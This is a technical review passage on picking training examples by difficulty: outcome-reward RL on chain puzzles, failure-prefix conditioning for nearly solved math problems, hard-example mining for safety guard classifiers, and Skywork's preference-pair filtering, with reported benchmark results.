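The case for easy examples is stronger in reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) analyses a puzzle with two chains of $n$ points each. The model receives all the links and a starting point, and must name the end of the chain that contains that point. It can write down intermediate points on the way.

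A simplified version shows why long puzzles teach so little. Suppose that at each step the model moves forward with probability 0.9 and otherwise jumps somewhere unrelated, after which it is equally likely to finish at either end. If the end is $k$ steps away and the probability of a jump is $h$, the chance of success is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-h)^k,$$

and reducing $h$ raises it at the rate $\tfrac{1}{2}k(1-h)^{k-1}$. With $h = 0.1$, that rate is 0.9 for a puzzle of two steps and 0.0015 for one of 100 steps, about 600 times smaller. At 200 steps it is below one ten-millionth. The model would benefit from jumping less on every puzzle, but only the short ones give it a usable signal.

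Ran-Milo and colleagues prove a version of this for a one-layer transformer without the usual nonlinearity in its attention. If every training puzzle requires at least a fixed fraction of $n$ steps, the model's behaviour barely changes for a training time that grows exponentially with $n$. If a fixed share $\rho$ of the puzzles starts within a constant distance of the end, the model learns to step forward with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ in a time of order $n^2/(\rho\varepsilon^2)$, and can then solve longer puzzles too. The proof assumes exact gradients and a model that already has a slight preference for moving forward. The second result also requires the other training puzzles to be hard enough, though this condition seems unnecessary in experiments.

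Success rates can hide this problem. A puzzle of 200 steps has a success rate of almost exactly 50%, where a yes-or-no reward varies most, so a method that selects questions by success rate would give it top priority. But the model is only guessing between two ends, so hardly any of the variation in reward depends on how well it reasons.

The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of arithmetic equations. After training only on problems of complexity 15, the model solved 52.9% of new problems at that level. Training on an even mixture of complexities 1 to 15 raised this to 96.2%, and a mixture of 1 to 10 reached 91.6% even though it contained no problems as hard as those in the test. Training on very simple problems alone failed. Including simple problems still helped substantially when the researchers held the number of difficulty levels, the share of the hardest level and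 the training budget fixed. Easy and hard problems were mixed throughout training, so the gain came from the choice of examples rather than from an easy-first order.

### When questions become too easy

A question that the model nearly always solves has the opposite problem. If every answer is correct, no answer's reward differs from the average, so GRPO neither reinforces nor discourages any of them. With 16 answers per question, this happens 44% of the time at a success rate of 95%, and 88% of the time at a success rate of 127 in 128. Some methods filter out these easy questions during training, which saves computation but also discards the rare mistakes that the model could still learn from.

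Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, make a model's rare mistakes easier to reach. They sampled 128 answers to each of 7,500 mathematics questions from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found 2,147 questions that it answered correctly 121 to 127 times. For each of these questions, they took one wrong answer and cut it off at the point from which the model still reached the correct answer about half the time. During training, the model had to continue from this partial answer.

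| Training questions | Average accuracy on five benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| No further training | 40.6 |
| The 2,147 nearly solved questions | 40.7 |
| All 7,500 questions | 40.9 |
| 2,147 new questions of medium difficulty | 44.0 |
| Nearly solved questions with failure prefixes | 44.5 |

The same questions gave almost no benefit in their original form, so the benefit came from the starting point. The half-point lead over new questions is too small to mean much. The method also produces hard examples whose labels are probably reliable, since the model reaches the recorded answer in at least 121 of 128 attempts.

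The method isn't very sensitive to where the wrong answer is cut. Cutting every wrong answer in half gave 44.3% and avoided searching for the best point. A second round with new mistakes raised the average to 45.0%, while training longer on the old prefixes didn't help. Adding the questions the model had not yet mastered lowered the first-round result to 42.3%, perhaps because many of them soon became too easy.

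Training on failures also made the model less likely to follow correct reasoning. Starting from the first 30% of a correct answer raised its accuracy by only 12.1 points, compared with 20.0 for the original model. Starting from the first 30% of a wrong answer lowered its accuracy by 6.5 points, compared with 12.0. Kim and colleagues tested only one small model, and only on mathematics. The method also can't use the 2,455 questions for which 128 attempts produced no mistakes.

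### Difficult examples for guard models

Most examples in a safety dataset quickly become easy for a guard model. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to reason before giving a safety label, then sampled four answers for every example in the WildGuardMix dataset. The model was correct all four times on 85% of the examples. The researchers treated examples with two or three correct answers as difficult, added extra copies of them to the original data, and ran a second round of fine-tuning.

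Average F1 rose by about half a percentage point, to 0.848. The second round also gave the model more training, so the difficult examples may not account for the whole gain. Another model in the same study reached 0.847 without a difficult-example round, after training on a mixture of examples with and without written reasoning.

Reinforcement learning on the difficult examples lowered average F1 by 1.1 points even in the best attempt, with a gain of one point on one benchmark and losses of one to two points on all the others. The reason is unclear. The labels may be ambiguous, or the model may be guessing, since it can earn the reward for a yes-or-no label without sound reasoning, much as it can in the two-chain puzzle.

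Ilin and colleagues dealt with noise by discarding the hardest examples. They computed a 300-million-parameter model's loss on each training example, dropped the 20% with the highest loss as likely errors, and kept the remaining examples with above-average loss, which they call "hard but learnable". Dropping 20% is a rule of thumb and could easily be too much. If only 2% of the labels are wrong, at least 90% of the discarded examples are correctly labelled, and they may include the rare distinctions the designer most wants.

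They used the selected examples to fine-tune a larger language model, which wrote 10,000 new examples for the classifier. Further training on these raised the classifier's F1 on three of four benchmarks, for instance from 0.818 to 0.848 on WildGuard. On ToxicChat, F1 fell from 0.686 to 0.572, although the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.737 to 0.783. This suggests that the classifier ranked prompts better but its threshold no longer suited the data. Because the classifier also received more data and more training, the result is only weak evidence about the selection rule.

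In *DT-Guard*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) treat two kinds of difficult example differently. After ordinary fine-tuning, their 4-billion-parameter guard model labels each training example three times. If the model is wrong all three times, they give it more supervised training on the correct reasoning and label. If it is right once or twice, they pair its correct answers with its incorrect ones and train it with DPO to prefer the correct ones. Both answers in a pair concern the same text, so the topic can't explain why one is better.

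Mislabelled examples would collect among those the model always gets wrong, so the developers checked the labels beforehand. Another language model relabelled the data. When it disagreed with the original label, it labelled the example three more times. Human experts reviewed examples when all three attempts agreed on a change, and examples with mixed results went into a "borderline" class. This should remove many errors, but not those that the relabelling model shares with the original annotators.

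Average F1 rose from 0.860 to 0.864 after the supervised round and to 0.878 after DPO. The supervised round raised F1 from 0.702 to 0.818 on Sorry-Bench but lowered it from 0.936 to 0.867 on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous. DPO brought the XSTest score back up to 0.929. The experiment didn't include equally long training on random examples or DPO on all the data for comparison, so it doesn't separate the effect of sorting the examples from that of the additional training.

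### Skywork's filter for preference pairs

Liu and colleagues went furthest in avoiding examples that were too hard when they assembled preference data for the Skywork reward models. They took safety pairs from WildGuardMix, where the preferred response was a refusal if the prompt was harmful and a helpful answer if it was harmless. They dropped the ordinary pairs, because an early reward model ranked most of them correctly, and kept the adversarial ones, whose prompts disguise their intent. Training on all the adversarial pairs did more harm than good (see the section on reweighting), so they kept only those the early model had ranked correctly.

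This filter removes pairs that are too easy to matter and pairs that the model gets wrong. It is nearly the reverse of focal loss, which gives the most weight to misranked pairs and brought no overall gain on the same data. But the evidence for the filter comes from an internal validation set, and Liu and colleagues give no figures.

They do give figures for the whole selection process, which cut 378,000 pairs to about 80,000. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 92.6% to 93.8% for the 27-billion-parameter model and from 91.8% to 92.5% for the 8-billion-parameter one. Training made two passes over each dataset, so the smaller one involved far fewer updates, and extra training can't explain the gain. Some training prompts overlapped with the benchmark, but removing most of those raised the averages further, to 94.3% and 93.1%.

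Most of the discarded pairs came from a different source, however, and the developers chose among those by subject and by another reward model's quality scores. The overall gain is therefore good evidence that selecting data helps, but much weaker evidence that selecting it by difficulty does. The difficulty filter also makes subtle distinctions harder to learn. Along with any mislabelled pairs, it discards every adversarial pair whose distinction the earlier model had not yet learned, so it mostly strengthens judgments the model could already make.
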